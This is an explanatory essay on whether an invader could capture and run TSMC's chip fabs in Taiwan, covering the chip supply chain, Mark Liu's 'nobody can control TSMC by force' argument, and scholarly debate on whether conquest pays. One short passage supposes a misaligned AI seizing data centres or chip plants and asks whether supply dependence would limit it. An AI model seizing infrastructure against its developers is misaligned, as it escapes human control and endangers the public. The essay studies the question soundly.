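# Can Advanced Chip Factories Be Captured? Taiwan, TSMC and the Case of a Misaligned AI

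## What a chip factory is, and why people say it cannot be captured

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Many of the companies best known for advanced chips, including Apple and Nvidia, own no fabs. They hire foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which started in 1987 and still does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. The People's Republic of China claims the island as its own and has not ruled out taking it by force.

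Many people inside and outside the chip industry think an invading army could not take TSMC's fabs and go on making chips in them. According to this view, the uncapturability argument, an invader would gain the buildings but not the ability to make leading-edge chips, meaning the most advanced generation in volume production at a given time. Judging the argument requires some knowledge of how a fab works, who supplies it, and what they supply.

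### One wafer through the fab

Making a chip starts with designers laying out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Their software comes mainly from three firms: Synopsys, Cadence Design Systems and Siemens EDA. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, puts the firms' combined share at 74%. Their software is hard to replace, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), because engineers have to test and approve the design tools, the libraries of circuit parts and the factory's process specifications as a set.

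A blank wafer then enters the fab. It is a polished disc of extremely pure silicon, 30 centimetres across in an advanced plant. Five firms supply about 90% of all wafers, and this one quite possibly came from Shin-Etsu Chemical or SUMCO, both Japanese. The fab builds the chip on the disc layer by layer, repeating roughly the same steps for each layer.

A machine first deposits a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator, over the whole wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid for which Japanese firms such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are important suppliers. In the next step, lithography, a scanner projects the image of one layer of the circuit onto the resist, and a chemical developer washes away the parts that the light has altered (with some resists, the parts it has not). Reactive gases then etch the film wherever the resist is gone. The fab strips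 off the remaining resist and cleans the wafer, and inspection machines look for defects and check that the new lines have the right width and line up with the layer below. The fab then repeats these steps on the same wafer to build up the circuit.

The fab prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells the machines. A fab cannot make chips of the 5-nanometre generation or smaller without them, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a study of the world's wafer capacity. Most of the other leading toolmakers are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) or Japanese (Tokyo Electron), and US companies have 47% of the whole equipment market, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025). Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply high-purity gases.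 *Purer than pure* (2025), which traces the supply of silicon, aluminium, neon and gold to the fab, found that only a few plants in the world can meet the chip industry's unusual purity demands.

The wafer goes through many hundreds of steps over months, and most of the difficulty lies in these steps. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each one independently leaves it unharmed 99.9% of the time, about 37% of chips (0.999^1000) still work at the end. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the share rises to about 90%. Real defects don't follow such a simple pattern, but the calculation shows why engineers care so much about yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and why two fabs with identical machines can have very different output.

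Packaging is the last step. Workers and machines cut the wafer into chips, mount them and add the electrical connections to other components. In an AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models, packaging also joins the processor to stacks of fast memory from SK hynix or Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) lists TSMC's advanced packaging plants as of December 2025, all of them in Taiwan. Even chips made in American fabs have to go to Taiwan for this step, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*.

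TSMC is in the middle of a long supply chain. Other companies build the scanners, write the design software and refine most of the gases. By Tung's figures, Taiwan imported more than US$2.3 billion of chipmaking equipment from the United States in the first half of 2025. Several of the chain's chokepoints, stages where buyers depend on one or a few suppliers they cannot soon replace, are in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. TSMC contributes the ability to make hundreds of steps on other companies' machines work together at high yield and in very large volume.

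### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan

The figure usually given for the concentration of advanced chip production is "more than 90%". Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, gives it as TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips, while The Straits Times gives it as Taiwan's. Hetzner (2022), in *Apple chipmaker boss Mark Liu warns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be a disaster*, traced a figure of 92% to a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group. *Artificial Intelligence* still gives the 92% figure, citing a source from 2021.

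Other counts are lower. Tom's Hardware reported a later set of figures from the same trade body. Evertiq published estimates by TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei. Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, collected forecasts from TrendForce and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). The nanometre numbers in the table are names of process generations. They no longer measure any part of the chip, but a smaller number still means a newer process.

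| Chips that count as advanced | What the figure measures | Taiwan's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm or smaller | Production, 2021 study | 92% | Hetzner |
| Below 10 nm | Production, 2022 | 69% | Tom's Hardware |
| 7 nm and beyond (EUV generations) | Capacity, 2023 | Nearly 80% | Evertiq |
| 16/14 nm and below | Capacity, 2023 | 68% | Evertiq |
| 6 nm and below | Capacity, forecast for 2029 | 61% | Tung |
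| 16 nm and below | Capacity, forecast for 2030 | 56% | Tung |

The gap between the first two rows is too wide for new construction to explain, so the analysts must have counted differently. The choice of cut-off also changed Taiwan's 2023 share by more than ten points. For the last quarter of 2025, TrendForce estimates TSMC's share of the three big foundries' advanced capacity (16 nm and below) at 69%, Samsung's at 21% and Intel's at 10%. More than 90% of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan, as is a still larger share of its advanced output. At least 62% of the three companies' advanced capacity is therefore on the island (69% × 90%).

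That is well below 90%, but it includes chips several generations old. The chips that matter most for AI are now moving from 4 nm to 3 nm, and Tung describes the 3 nm market as having close to a single supplier for now. The 90% figure may still be about right for those chips. It does not extend to everything at the frontier, since Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

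Two other numbers often cited in these discussions measure something else. TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), but that includes revenue from both old and new chips. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects a share of 44% for the year, because IDC defines the industry more broadly, including companies that make their own chips.

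Other fabs could not fill the gap quickly. The OECD database lists 48 fabs worldwide that can make logic chips below 20 nm, and a plant built for analog or power chips cannot switch to making them.

### What Mark Liu told CNN

The best-known version of the argument that chip factories cannot be captured comes from Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman. In June 2022, a senior economist in the Chinese government said that China should seize TSMC if the West ever imposed sanctions like those on Russia, according to TechSpot's *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"*. Liu made his argument some weeks later in an interview with the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria, which CNN (2022) aired on 31 July.

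Zakaria asked whether Beijing might want control of such a valuable asset. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," Liu replied. He said an invasion would leave the factory inoperable because it depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and the software that diagnoses engineering faults. Near the end, Zakaria suggested that the Chinese would "find they've taken over nothing if they come in", and Liu agreed.

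Liu knew better than almost anyone what his fabs consumed, so his word is good evidence for the list of foreign inputs. It is weaker evidence for his conclusion that the fabs cannot be captured, because customers and a possible invader were listening, and a chairman who thought his plants were easy to capture would be unlikely to say so on television. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, supports Liu on the inputs. Miller told Fortune (2023) that every fab in Taiwan needs regular spare parts, gases and chemicals from abroad.

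Two of Liu's other remarks to CNN receive less attention. Asked why nobody else could make chips like TSMC's, he answered that others can, "just a few years later". He also said that during the pandemic, TSMC engineers wore augmented-reality lenses to work with engineers in the Netherlands and California. This shows that TSMC relies closely on its suppliers' staff, and that they can provide some of their help remotely.

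### The argument in steps

Liu gave a conclusion and a few reasons for it. Written out in full, the argument needs more:

1. A leading-edge fab needs continuous inputs from abroad: materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and technical support.
2. An invasion would end those inputs.
3. The fab also needs engineers whose knowledge an army does not seize along with the building.
4. The conqueror could not replace either the inputs or the engineers in a useful time.
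5. So conquest yields the buildings without the capability.

Many people then take a further step:

6. Because a conqueror would gain so little, the fabs' fragility deters an invasion.

According to this argument, a captured fab would stop if foreign supplies were cut off and the conqueror could not replace them. It would also stop if the engineers fled or refused to help. Either problem would be enough on its own, so a critic has to rebut both points.

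Premise 2 is a prediction about politics and war. It holds only if foreign governments ban the exports and maintain the ban, or if fighting or a blockade keeps ships away. If Taiwan surrendered quickly and trade resumed, premise 1 would still be true but the conclusion would be false. Premise 4 matters most and is the hardest to define, because "a useful time" depends on what the conqueror wants. A three-year delay would ruin a phone company, but a state that plans over decades might accept it. Liu's phrase "just a few years later" could describe a delay that is acceptable or one that is too long.

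Premise 6 is about motives. It requires that the people deciding on war believe the conclusion, and that chips weigh heavily in their decision. It is easy to confuse with another argument Liu made in the same interview, that China buys TSMC's chips, would lose them in a war, and so will "think twice". That argument is closer to what Taiwanese people mean by the island's "silicon shield". There, the deterrent would be the loss of chip supplies, whereas in premise 6 it is that the fabs would not be worth capturing. An attacker could see no value in capturing the fabs and still dread losing their output, or could want the fabs and hardly mind the interruption.

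### Four degrees of capture

"Capability" in step 5 is vague, and people who disagree about capture often have different things in mind. A conqueror might achieve any of four levels of success.

The lowest level of capture is to hold the plant, with soldiers in control of the site and the machines intact. The next is to run it, turning wafers into working chips, perhaps at a poor yield and only while the stocks of gas and chemicals last. Above that is to maintain it for years, which takes replacement parts, fresh supplies and people who can repair what breaks. The highest is to upgrade it to the next generation of chip technology, which would take new machines and something like TSMC's research organisation of nearly 7,000 people in Taiwan.

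The claim that a chip factory cannot be captured is plainly false if capture means holding the plant, which is a military matter. The claim looks strongest if capture means improving the plant's technology. TSMC expects to begin mass production of its 1.4 nm-class process in the second half of 2028, so a fab that stayed at 3 nm would fall behind the leading edge even if it ran perfectly. We need evidence to judge the two levels in between, running the plant and keeping it running. The answer could differ between them, since a conqueror might run a captured line for a few months and then fail to maintain it.

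The value of a partial success depends on how much capacity the conqueror already has. As of September 2025, the OECD put Taiwan's capacity for logic chips below 20 nm at 1.55 million wafers a month, in units of 8-inch wafers, against 0.39 million for China. If China captured a quarter of Taiwan's capacity and kept it running, it would roughly double its own. A planner in Beijing might consider that a success even if China still couldn't match TSMC.

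Liu described a fab that stops because nothing arrives from outside. Its machines remain, so it might start again, after long repair and recalibration, if trade resumed or the conqueror found other suppliers. A deliberately wrecked fab could not be restarted this way. Proposals to bomb TSMC's plants in an invasion, or to disable their EUV machines remotely, concern deliberate destruction, which would be needed most if the argument that fabs cannot be captured were wrong.

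A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would oppose. Such a system might one day seize data centres or chip plants and, like the conqueror, depend on other people to keep them running. Would it face the same limit, and would that limit end once the AI could run the chip supply chain itself?

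## The older debate on whether conquering industry pays

Political scientists were debating whether conquering industry pays long before Mark Liu spoke to CNN. Many believed that conquering a modern country no longer paid, because a nationalistic population would strike, work slowly and commit sabotage until the occupation cost more than it brought in. Peter Liberman disagreed, arguing in *The Spoils of Conquest* (1993) and at greater length in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless invader can repress opposition and make an industrial society work for it.

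Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepted much of this but still doubted that conquest paid. Brooks argued that even if everyone in a conquered country went quietly back to work, the conqueror would gain less than earlier conquerors had, because companies in rich countries no longer kept all their production inside one border. He later developed the idea in a book, *Producing Security* (2005). His argument is the general theory behind Liu's claim about TSMC, but Brooks thought only that conquest would bring in much less than it used to, while Liu agreed that the Chinese would have "taken over nothing".

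### Brooks's four changes

Brooks named four changes in how companies produce things, and he didn't think any of them was decisive alone. The most familiar is that firms have dispersed their production. In the past, an army that captured a car industry could take over nearly everything needed to build the car. By the 1990s the engine might come from one country, the body panels from another and the transmission from a third, so capturing all of it could mean conquering several countries. A captured transmission factory would still be worth something, but to make cars, the conqueror would have to build a plant for the missing parts, convert an existing one, or buy the parts on the open market. An earlier conqueror would not have had these costs.

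The conqueror could sell the transmissions abroad instead, but Brooks expected that business to fade. The carmaker would worry about military reprisals, confiscation, broken transport links and sanctions, and would gradually move its orders elsewhere. If it owned the captured factory, it would also stop paying for improvements, and the factory would soon be out of date.

A conqueror would find it harder to buy supplies for a captured fab than for the transmission factory, but would be in a stronger position when selling the fab's output. Buying parts for an EUV scanner requires permission from foreign governments, and a conqueror who built or converted a plant to make the scanners would have to do what only ASML has done. Brooks assumed that customers could go elsewhere, since multinationals often keep several suppliers for one component, but buyers of TSMC's 3 nm chips mostly can't. He did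 allow that a conqueror who holds an important stage of production with few substitutes may have real bargaining power until buyers find another source. Whoever held TSMC's fabs in working order could offer chips in exchange for photoresist and spare parts.

Premise 2 of the uncapturability argument, that an invasion would end the foreign inputs, holds only if foreign governments refuse the offer. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* argues that states often have ample reason to trade with their enemies during a war, and that the incentive grows as their economies become more interdependent. An embargo on a captured TSMC would deprive the embargoing countries of chips they could not get anywhere else. The Netherlands already keeps ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so governments will give up some business for security. But losing a customer is much easier to bear than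 losing the supply of advanced chips, and nobody knows how long an embargo that caused such a shortage would last.

Brooks next describes a change in research. Companies used to develop technology mostly by themselves, but rising cost and complexity pushed many of them into alliances, often with competitors. By one count he cites, new alliances in information technology and biotechnology rose from an average of 6.5 a year in 1970–75 to 271 a year in 1984–87. In one of his examples, IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed in 1992 to share the cost of developing a new chip. A conqueror who captures one partner gets only part of the technology, and the other partners can look for a new ally outside the war zone.

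Broken alliances would hurt a fab most when it tried to develop its next manufacturing process. TSMC already has a working process for the chips it makes today, and its partners cannot take that process back. Developing the next one requires close work with ASML and other toolmakers, who would have little reason to help an occupier. Brooks adds that an attack may hurt the attacker's own companies by destroying the foreign firms they work with. For example, if the fighting damaged TSMC's plants, it would hurt Chinese companies that rely on TSMC to make the chips they design.

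When companies can buy the most valuable parts of another country's economy through foreign investment, their government has less reason to conquer it. Brooks's example is Canada, which the United States could easily conquer but has no reason to. By 1989, a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American ones.

This argument hardly applies to Taiwan. Brooks applied it to the United States, Britain, Germany and France, the four countries he thought most able to conquer an advanced economy. All four were also among the world's five largest foreign investors. He did not include China. Taiwan restricts mainland investment in its chip industry, so Beijing cannot gain control of TSMC by buying shares. China's claim to the island also has little to do with acquiring companies.

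Brooks writes most about the change to economies that depend on knowledge. Skilled people can flee, though he gives this point little weight by itself because a fast-moving conqueror could close the borders. Machines taken home as loot lose much of their value without the workers trained to run and service them, a problem the Soviet Union faced when it removed equipment from the Zeiss optical works after 1945. The other two difficulties concern innovation:

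- New technology needs investors who will accept risk, and they fear confiscation. An invader has no courts or elections to restrain it in the conquered territory, so its promises not to confiscate are hard to believe. It has to supply the capital itself, at the expense of its own economy, or borrow at high interest.
- A foreman can see whether a labourer is digging. He cannot easily see whether an engineer is stalling or thinking through a hard problem. The conqueror therefore watches its skilled workers closely, and Brooks cites research suggesting that close supervision reduces innovation.

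The shortage of investors would probably matter less to China than to most conquerors, since the state already pays for much of its chip industry. Supervising the engineers would be a harder problem. The process has hundreds of steps, and an engineer could lower the yield by setting one of them slightly wrong. A supervisor who didn't know the process well might mistake the result for an ordinary defect.

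Most of these mechanisms work slowly. Timid investors, lost research partners and stifled engineers would keep a captured fab from reaching the next generation of chips, but would not stop it from making current chips in the month after its capture. Of Brooks's four changes, only dispersed production could stop a fab that quickly if its staff kept working, so Liu's claim that an invader would find the factory inoperable depends mainly on dispersed production.

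Brooks deduced his conclusions and acknowledged that he had hardly any cases to test them on. No state had conquered a country with a highly globalised economy. The nearest example after 1945 was the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe, and Brooks considered it a weak test because those economies lagged far behind the West.

### What ruthless occupiers took

Liberman had more history to work with. He studied Germany's occupation of Belgium, Luxembourg and northern France in the First World War, the occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, Japan's empire from 1910 to 1945, Nazi Germany's occupation of Western Europe, and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. He judged that most of these paid. The two exceptions were Belgium in the First World War and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and he blamed both on occupiers who were not ruthless enough.

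He set other conditions besides ruthlessness. The conquered territory had to be developed enough to be worth exploiting, and the occupier had to put economic gain ahead of its other geopolitical aims. An occupier that meant to build up industry also had to stay long enough for the investment to pay off.

Liberman thought modernisation gave an occupier more ways to control people, rather than making conquest harder. People who no longer farm must work for wages or go hungry. Another political scientist, Stephen Van Evera, had objected that high-technology economies need a free flow of information, including foreign publications and travel, which an occupier would have to ban. Liberman replied that the same technology also helps the police watch people.

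He measured the gain by comparing the rate at which a conqueror could extract resources from a captured economy with the rate at which it could extract them from its own. If the captured economy's rate was half as high, that economy would count for half. From his cases he concluded that valuing a conquered country at half of a committed ally was, if anything, conservative.

If this held for fabs, China could use half of Taiwan's capacity for logic chips below 20 nm after a conquest, which would triple its own total by the OECD's count. But Liberman's figure of one half is for whole economies, where a shortage in one place leaves most of the rest working. A steelworks with half its usual coal can still make a good deal of steel, whereas a fab that has everything else it needs makes no chips once its stocks of photoresist run out. A fab's output is limited by its scarcest essential input, which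 an average over a whole economy doesn't show.

Much of the heavy industry in Liberman's cases ran mainly on coal, iron ore, electricity and labour, which the occupier had or could get. Germany mined large amounts of coal at home, and after 1940 it also controlled the coalfields of Belgium and northern France. In the Ruhr, coal was much of what the occupiers had come for. The occupier's engineers also understood the plants. A German engineer could run a Belgian steelworks, and Japan was more industrialised than its colonies and had built their factories.

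At least one of these occupiers did face an embargo. Germany exploited Western Europe while a British blockade cut the continent off from much of its overseas trade, though Liberman left the cost of outside sanctions out of his accounting. Germany lacked enough natural rubber and oil, for example, so it made synthetic versions of both. Industry in occupied Europe kept working partly because German chemists already knew how to replace some of what the blockade had stopped. The case therefore supports premise 1, that factories need their inputs, but leaves premise 4 open, because losing foreign suppliers stops production only if the conqueror cannot find or make substitutes in time.

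The Soviet case comes closest to a conqueror taking industries more advanced than its own, at least in parts of East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but it is also where Liberman's evidence is weakest. He showed that the Soviet Union took substantial resources out of East Germany just after the war. Brooks points out that it got little from the other countries it occupied, and that the empire later became expensive. A RAND study put the empire's cost at up to 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, nearly two-thirds of it spent in Eastern Europe. As late as 1988, an official report estimated that Moscow was subsidising its East European allies by $17 billion a year. These losses had political as well as industrial causes, so they don't prove that a backward conqueror must fail, but Liberman still lacks a clear case of a conqueror profiting from industries more advanced than its own, as China would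 need to do.

Brooks also objected that Liberman examined only occupations in which the conqueror had won and gained enough control to try to extract something. Countries that fall easily may also be easy to exploit, so the sample could make conquest look more profitable than it usually is. This objection matters less for Taiwan, because easy conquests may be the right comparison for the scenario in which capture is most likely to succeed. China would be most likely to capture the fabs intact if the island fell quickly. More of the engineers would still be there, and foreign governments might be more willing to resume trade than after a long war.

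The difference in inputs explains much of the disagreement between Brooks and Liberman, but they also disagree about whether people can keep inventing while closely watched. None of the occupations shows whether this is possible in an industry that has to replace its technology every few years.

### Oil fields and supply networks

Some resources remain useful to a conqueror that has lost all its foreign partners. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, cite the oil, gas and farmland that Russia sought in Ukraine, and the oil fields that Japan seized in what is now Indonesia during the Second World War. In these cases, a state that conquers the territory also captures the resource. Pham and Scholten argue that a fab is different because the materials it turns into chips come from companies in countries that the conqueror does not control.

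Oil fields also depend on things outside them, though less than chip factories do. An oil field needs pumps and a way to get the oil to users. Japan captured oil fields but lost much of the oil at sea when American submarines sank its tankers. Still, many countries can make pumps and tankers, and a state strong enough to seize an oil field can probably make its own. ASML's lithography machines are much harder to replace, and occupying Taiwan would not give an army control of the company.

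From China's point of view, the EUV scanners already installed in TSMC's plants resemble an oil field. China cannot currently buy these machines, but if it captured them undamaged, it could use them for as long as they ran without ASML's help. The contrast between resources and networks therefore matters more for maintaining the fabs than for running them until the first important part fails.

Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten, both scholars of international politics, think the idea of the silicon shield gives TSMC too much of the credit for protecting Taiwan. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have more reason to invade, because it could seize the fabs and reach the technological frontier at once. In their view, China can't do this because TSMC depends on a network that extends beyond Taiwan. They call this network a "silicon testudo",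 after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

The network extends well beyond the companies that sell directly to TSMC. ASML's scanners rely on light sources from TRUMPF and optics from Zeiss, two German firms, so a conqueror who controlled ASML would still depend on Germany. Pham and Scholten go too far when they say that removing any one of TSMC's outside suppliers breaks the chain. Removing ASML would eventually break it, but removing one of the five big wafer makers would only hurt, because the other four could supply some of the missing wafers. For such inputs, the shield holds only if the sellers or their governments act together.

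### Testing the idea on international crises

Pham and Scholten tested the broader theory in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), published in the *Review of International Political Economy*. A global value chain is a production process spread over several countries. Pham and Scholten expected trade within such chains to prevent escalation much more than ordinary trade does, because a conqueror cannot seize the inputs that come from earlier stages abroad.

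The study compares all international crises by whether they escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which records the conditions present in each case and identifies combinations that regularly go with an outcome. The method suits wars because they usually have several causes acting together. The main result is that, on the whole, production chains make escalation less likely, though the study doesn't estimate how much a given amount of trade lowers the chance of war, as a statistical regression might. A separate case study then traces the mechanism in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

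An earlier conference version of the theory, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), introduced a variable for the internationally sourced inputs of traded goods. Foreign content is easier to find in trade data than a chokepoint, but it doesn't show whether a supplier can be replaced. A car might contain many foreign parts that a dozen companies sell, whereas a fab might depend on a machine that only one company makes. Evidence that foreign inputs discourage wars in general therefore only indirectly supports the claim that ASML's monopoly discourages a war over Taiwan.

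There is also evidence that the amount of trade matters, a factor Pham and Scholten play down. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* used data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Because countries at peace tend to trade more anyway, it looked at changes in trade that came from improvements in air transport relative to shipping, which helped some pairs more than others. It found that more trade significantly reduced both the probability and the intensity of conflict. This is consistent with some goods deterring conflict more than others, but it suggests that China's ordinary trade with its neighbours and the West might restrain it even if it could make every part of a chip at home.

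Neither study measures whether a conqueror can run the factories it captures. A crisis may stay peaceful because leaders fear losing trade, because they fear the other side's army, or because they expect to gain nothing from taking the land. Only the last reason fits the argument that factories cannot be captured, and it is hard to separate from the other two by counting the crises that escalated.

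### When dependence leads to war

Dale Copeland, a scholar of international relations, thinks trade can make a country either more or less likely to go to war. In his trade-expectations theory, dependence on trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect their access to foreign markets and resources to continue. Once a highly dependent state expects to be cut off, it may decide to fight while it still can.

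The more a state would suffer from being cut off from trade, the more its choice depends on what it expects other states to do. Let *B* be what the state gains if trade continues, *C* what it suffers if others cut it off, and *p* the probability that its leaders give to trade continuing. The expected value of trade is then *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. If *B* is 10 and *C* is 30, trade is worth 6 to a leader who is 90% confident that it will continue, but −6 to one who is only 60% confident. The break-even point is 75%. If deeper dependence raises *C* to 90, the break-even point rises to 90%.

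Older realists, who see world politics mainly as a contest for power and security, made related arguments. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites Albert Hirschman's point that one-sided dependence lets one state coerce another, and Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin's view that interdependence makes states vulnerable and so leads to conflict. CSIS nevertheless considers the evidence that trade reduces war strong.

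Copeland's theory fits oil better than chips. A state that fears an oil embargo can solve that problem by taking an oil field, but taking Taiwan would not give a state a lasting supply of ASML's machines or American design software. Pham and Scholten rely on this difference when they argue that chokepoints deter where ordinary trade might not. But their argument covers only goods that conquest cannot deliver. China might also fear losing Taiwanese chips, and its leaders could see invasion as a way to secure them if they believed the fabs would keep running.

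China's expectations about trade have moved in both directions. The United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to join its restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which gave China good reason to expect further cuts. The Trump administration then lifted restrictions on design software in July 2025 and, in January 2026, began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 AI chips case by case. In Copeland's terms, tighter controls lower *p*, looser ones raise it, and repeated changes make any estimate of it hard to trust.

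Pham and Scholten also worry that export controls push a country to develop its own version of a machine it has been denied. If it succeeds, it no longer risks losing the foreign one by going to war. They also warn that if the United States made enough chips at home, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan. They therefore recommend narrow export controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them, and spreading new fabs among allies instead of building a complete American supply chain.

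Their advice assumes that the risk of war is spread over many years. They concede that someone who thinks an invasion is likely soon, and much less likely later, might reasonably prefer to keep the technological lead now and accept a more self-sufficient China afterwards.

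## Machines, materials and software that come from abroad

If a captured fab would stop because its supplies are produced in many countries, how soon it stopped would depend on which foreign input ran out first. A fab uses gas every hour, but a lithography machine may run for months before it needs a new part. Premises 1 and 2 of the uncapturability argument, that a fab needs continuous inputs from abroad and that an invasion would end them, apply equally to gas and parts. But a conqueror who loses production within a month is in a very different position from one whose output declines over two years.

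### EUV scanners

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The vaporised tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Nearly every material absorbs this light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors where older scanners use lenses. A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers the light close to the droplets. More mirrors carry it to the photomask, a plate that holds the pattern of one circuit layer, and from there to the wafer. The machine has more than 100,000 parts.

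Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of EUV light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections (0.7^10). If dirt and wear lowered the reflectivity of all ten mirrors from 70% to 67%, the wafer would receive about 36% less light, and the scanner would have to expose every wafer for longer. In practice the collector degrades fastest, because tin lands on it, and technicians have to replace it from time to time. In a 2019 account of a scanner, EUV Litho, which runs workshops on the technology, named the tin droplet generator as another major source of downtime. ASML was already making both parts easier to service by then, so TSMC's scanners probably stop less often today.

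Keeping these machines running takes a lot of people. ASML employs about 10,000 customer support staff, who work around the clock in its customers' fabs and use diagnostic software to schedule repairs before a machine stops. TRUMPF, which makes the laser, trains ASML's staff to do more than 95% of the service work on it. TRUMPF's head of laser service told Schilling, in *The reliability of our products is key*, that TRUMPF's own specialists do the rest and can give telephone support within 30 minutes. With all this support, he said, the laser is available more than 99% of the time.

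A conqueror would probably lose foreign suppliers' help but keep some of their spare parts. TRUMPF has one of its spare parts centres in Taiwan and stores parts and tools at its customers' sites. An army that took the fabs could take these too, but they might not last long. According to Silicon Semiconductor, one supplier of support systems for EUV scanners uses failure records to decide which parts to keep near its customers. Stocks chosen this way cover the most likely failures until the next delivery, and a fab would need far more to get through a year on its own.

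The published estimates of how long a scanner would last without service are for immersion scanners, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and that ASML still sells and services in China. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites one unnamed expert who said that ASML's tools need the company's maintenance about every six months. It predicts that China's fleet would degrade significantly within a year without that maintenance. The American Enterprise Institute also gives six months, though its source may be the same expert. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) predicts that yields in Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk's *Lithography* gives a more optimistic assessment, saying that the machines can often run for months without maintenance and for much longer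 before they need a part, although every one will eventually be useless without spares.

All four estimates are predictions, because ASML still services most of its machines in China. CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute want governments to ban that servicing, which gives them a reason to emphasise how much it matters. EUV scanners are more complicated than immersion scanners and would probably run down sooner. Still, the decline in all four estimates takes months, so losing ASML's help would do little to stop a conqueror from running the plant at first, but would prevent them from maintaining it for years.

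### The other machines

A fab also depends on foreign companies for the tools that deposit films, etch them and inspect the result. American firms have a near-monopoly on some types of each, according to Fuller, a scholar of China's chip industry. The reactive gases in an etching chamber slowly eat away at the chamber, so its inner parts are replaced on a schedule. ASM's *Spares and services* describes kits of refurbished and tested parts that let technicians change a whole set at once. TRUMPF makes plasma generators, which supply the energy for coating wafers. When one fails, the fab installs a spare and sends the broken one to a service centre. In early 2025 TRUMPF was investing in a site in Taiwan that could repair generators in large numbers.

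Large fabs have many copies of most of these tools, so a few failures would reduce output without ending it. If the inspection tools broke down, wafers could keep moving along the line, but engineers would no longer see which step was spoiling them. A conqueror might then have a fab that looked busy but produced far fewer usable chips. For a chip that goes through 1,000 steps, a drop in the average success rate per step from 99.99% to 99.95% cuts the share of working chips from about 90% to about 61%.

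### Gases, chemicals and photoresist

Some chips take as many as 500 specialised chemicals to make, according to an OECD count cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. A fab can get some of these locally. Gas companies usually separate nitrogen from the air at or near the plant, for example. But Taiwan has to import helium, which comes mostly from natural gas fields. Fabs use helium to cool wafers, carry reactive gases and find leaks in vacuum chambers, and they have no workable substitute, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

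In 2026 a war in the Middle East cut off most of Taiwan's helium supply. The island's chipmakers had bought nearly 88% of their rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Iranian strikes hit Qatar's main gas complex on 28 February, and the operator stopped production two days later, which removed about 30% of the world's helium from the market. Tom's Hardware expected the shortage to affect fabs within weeks.

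The factories kept running. In April, TSMC's finance chief said the company had suppliers in several regions and safety stock, and expected no near-term effect from the war (Business Recorder, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production after ten weeks. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more of these gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026).

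This is good evidence that a fab can keep running after losing the main supplier of an essential gas, but weaker evidence that a captured fab could, because TSMC had money, time and other countries willing to sell to it. The replacement gas now comes largely from the country most likely to lead an embargo. Unless China could send enough of its own, a captured fab would have only the gas in its tanks, and there are few public figures on how much that is.

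Photoresist is also hard to stockpile, because it is a carefully balanced mixture that slowly changes in the bottle, even when refrigerated. Manufacturers typically give it a shelf life of several months to about a year, so TSMC could not store enough to last several years. A conqueror could try using expired resist, or a similar one from another maker, but small differences in these mixtures can be very expensive. In January 2019, a batch of resist with an abnormal ingredient damaged so many wafers at one TSMC fab that the company expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter. Before using a new resist, engineers normally run test wafers and adjust other production steps to suit it, which can take months.

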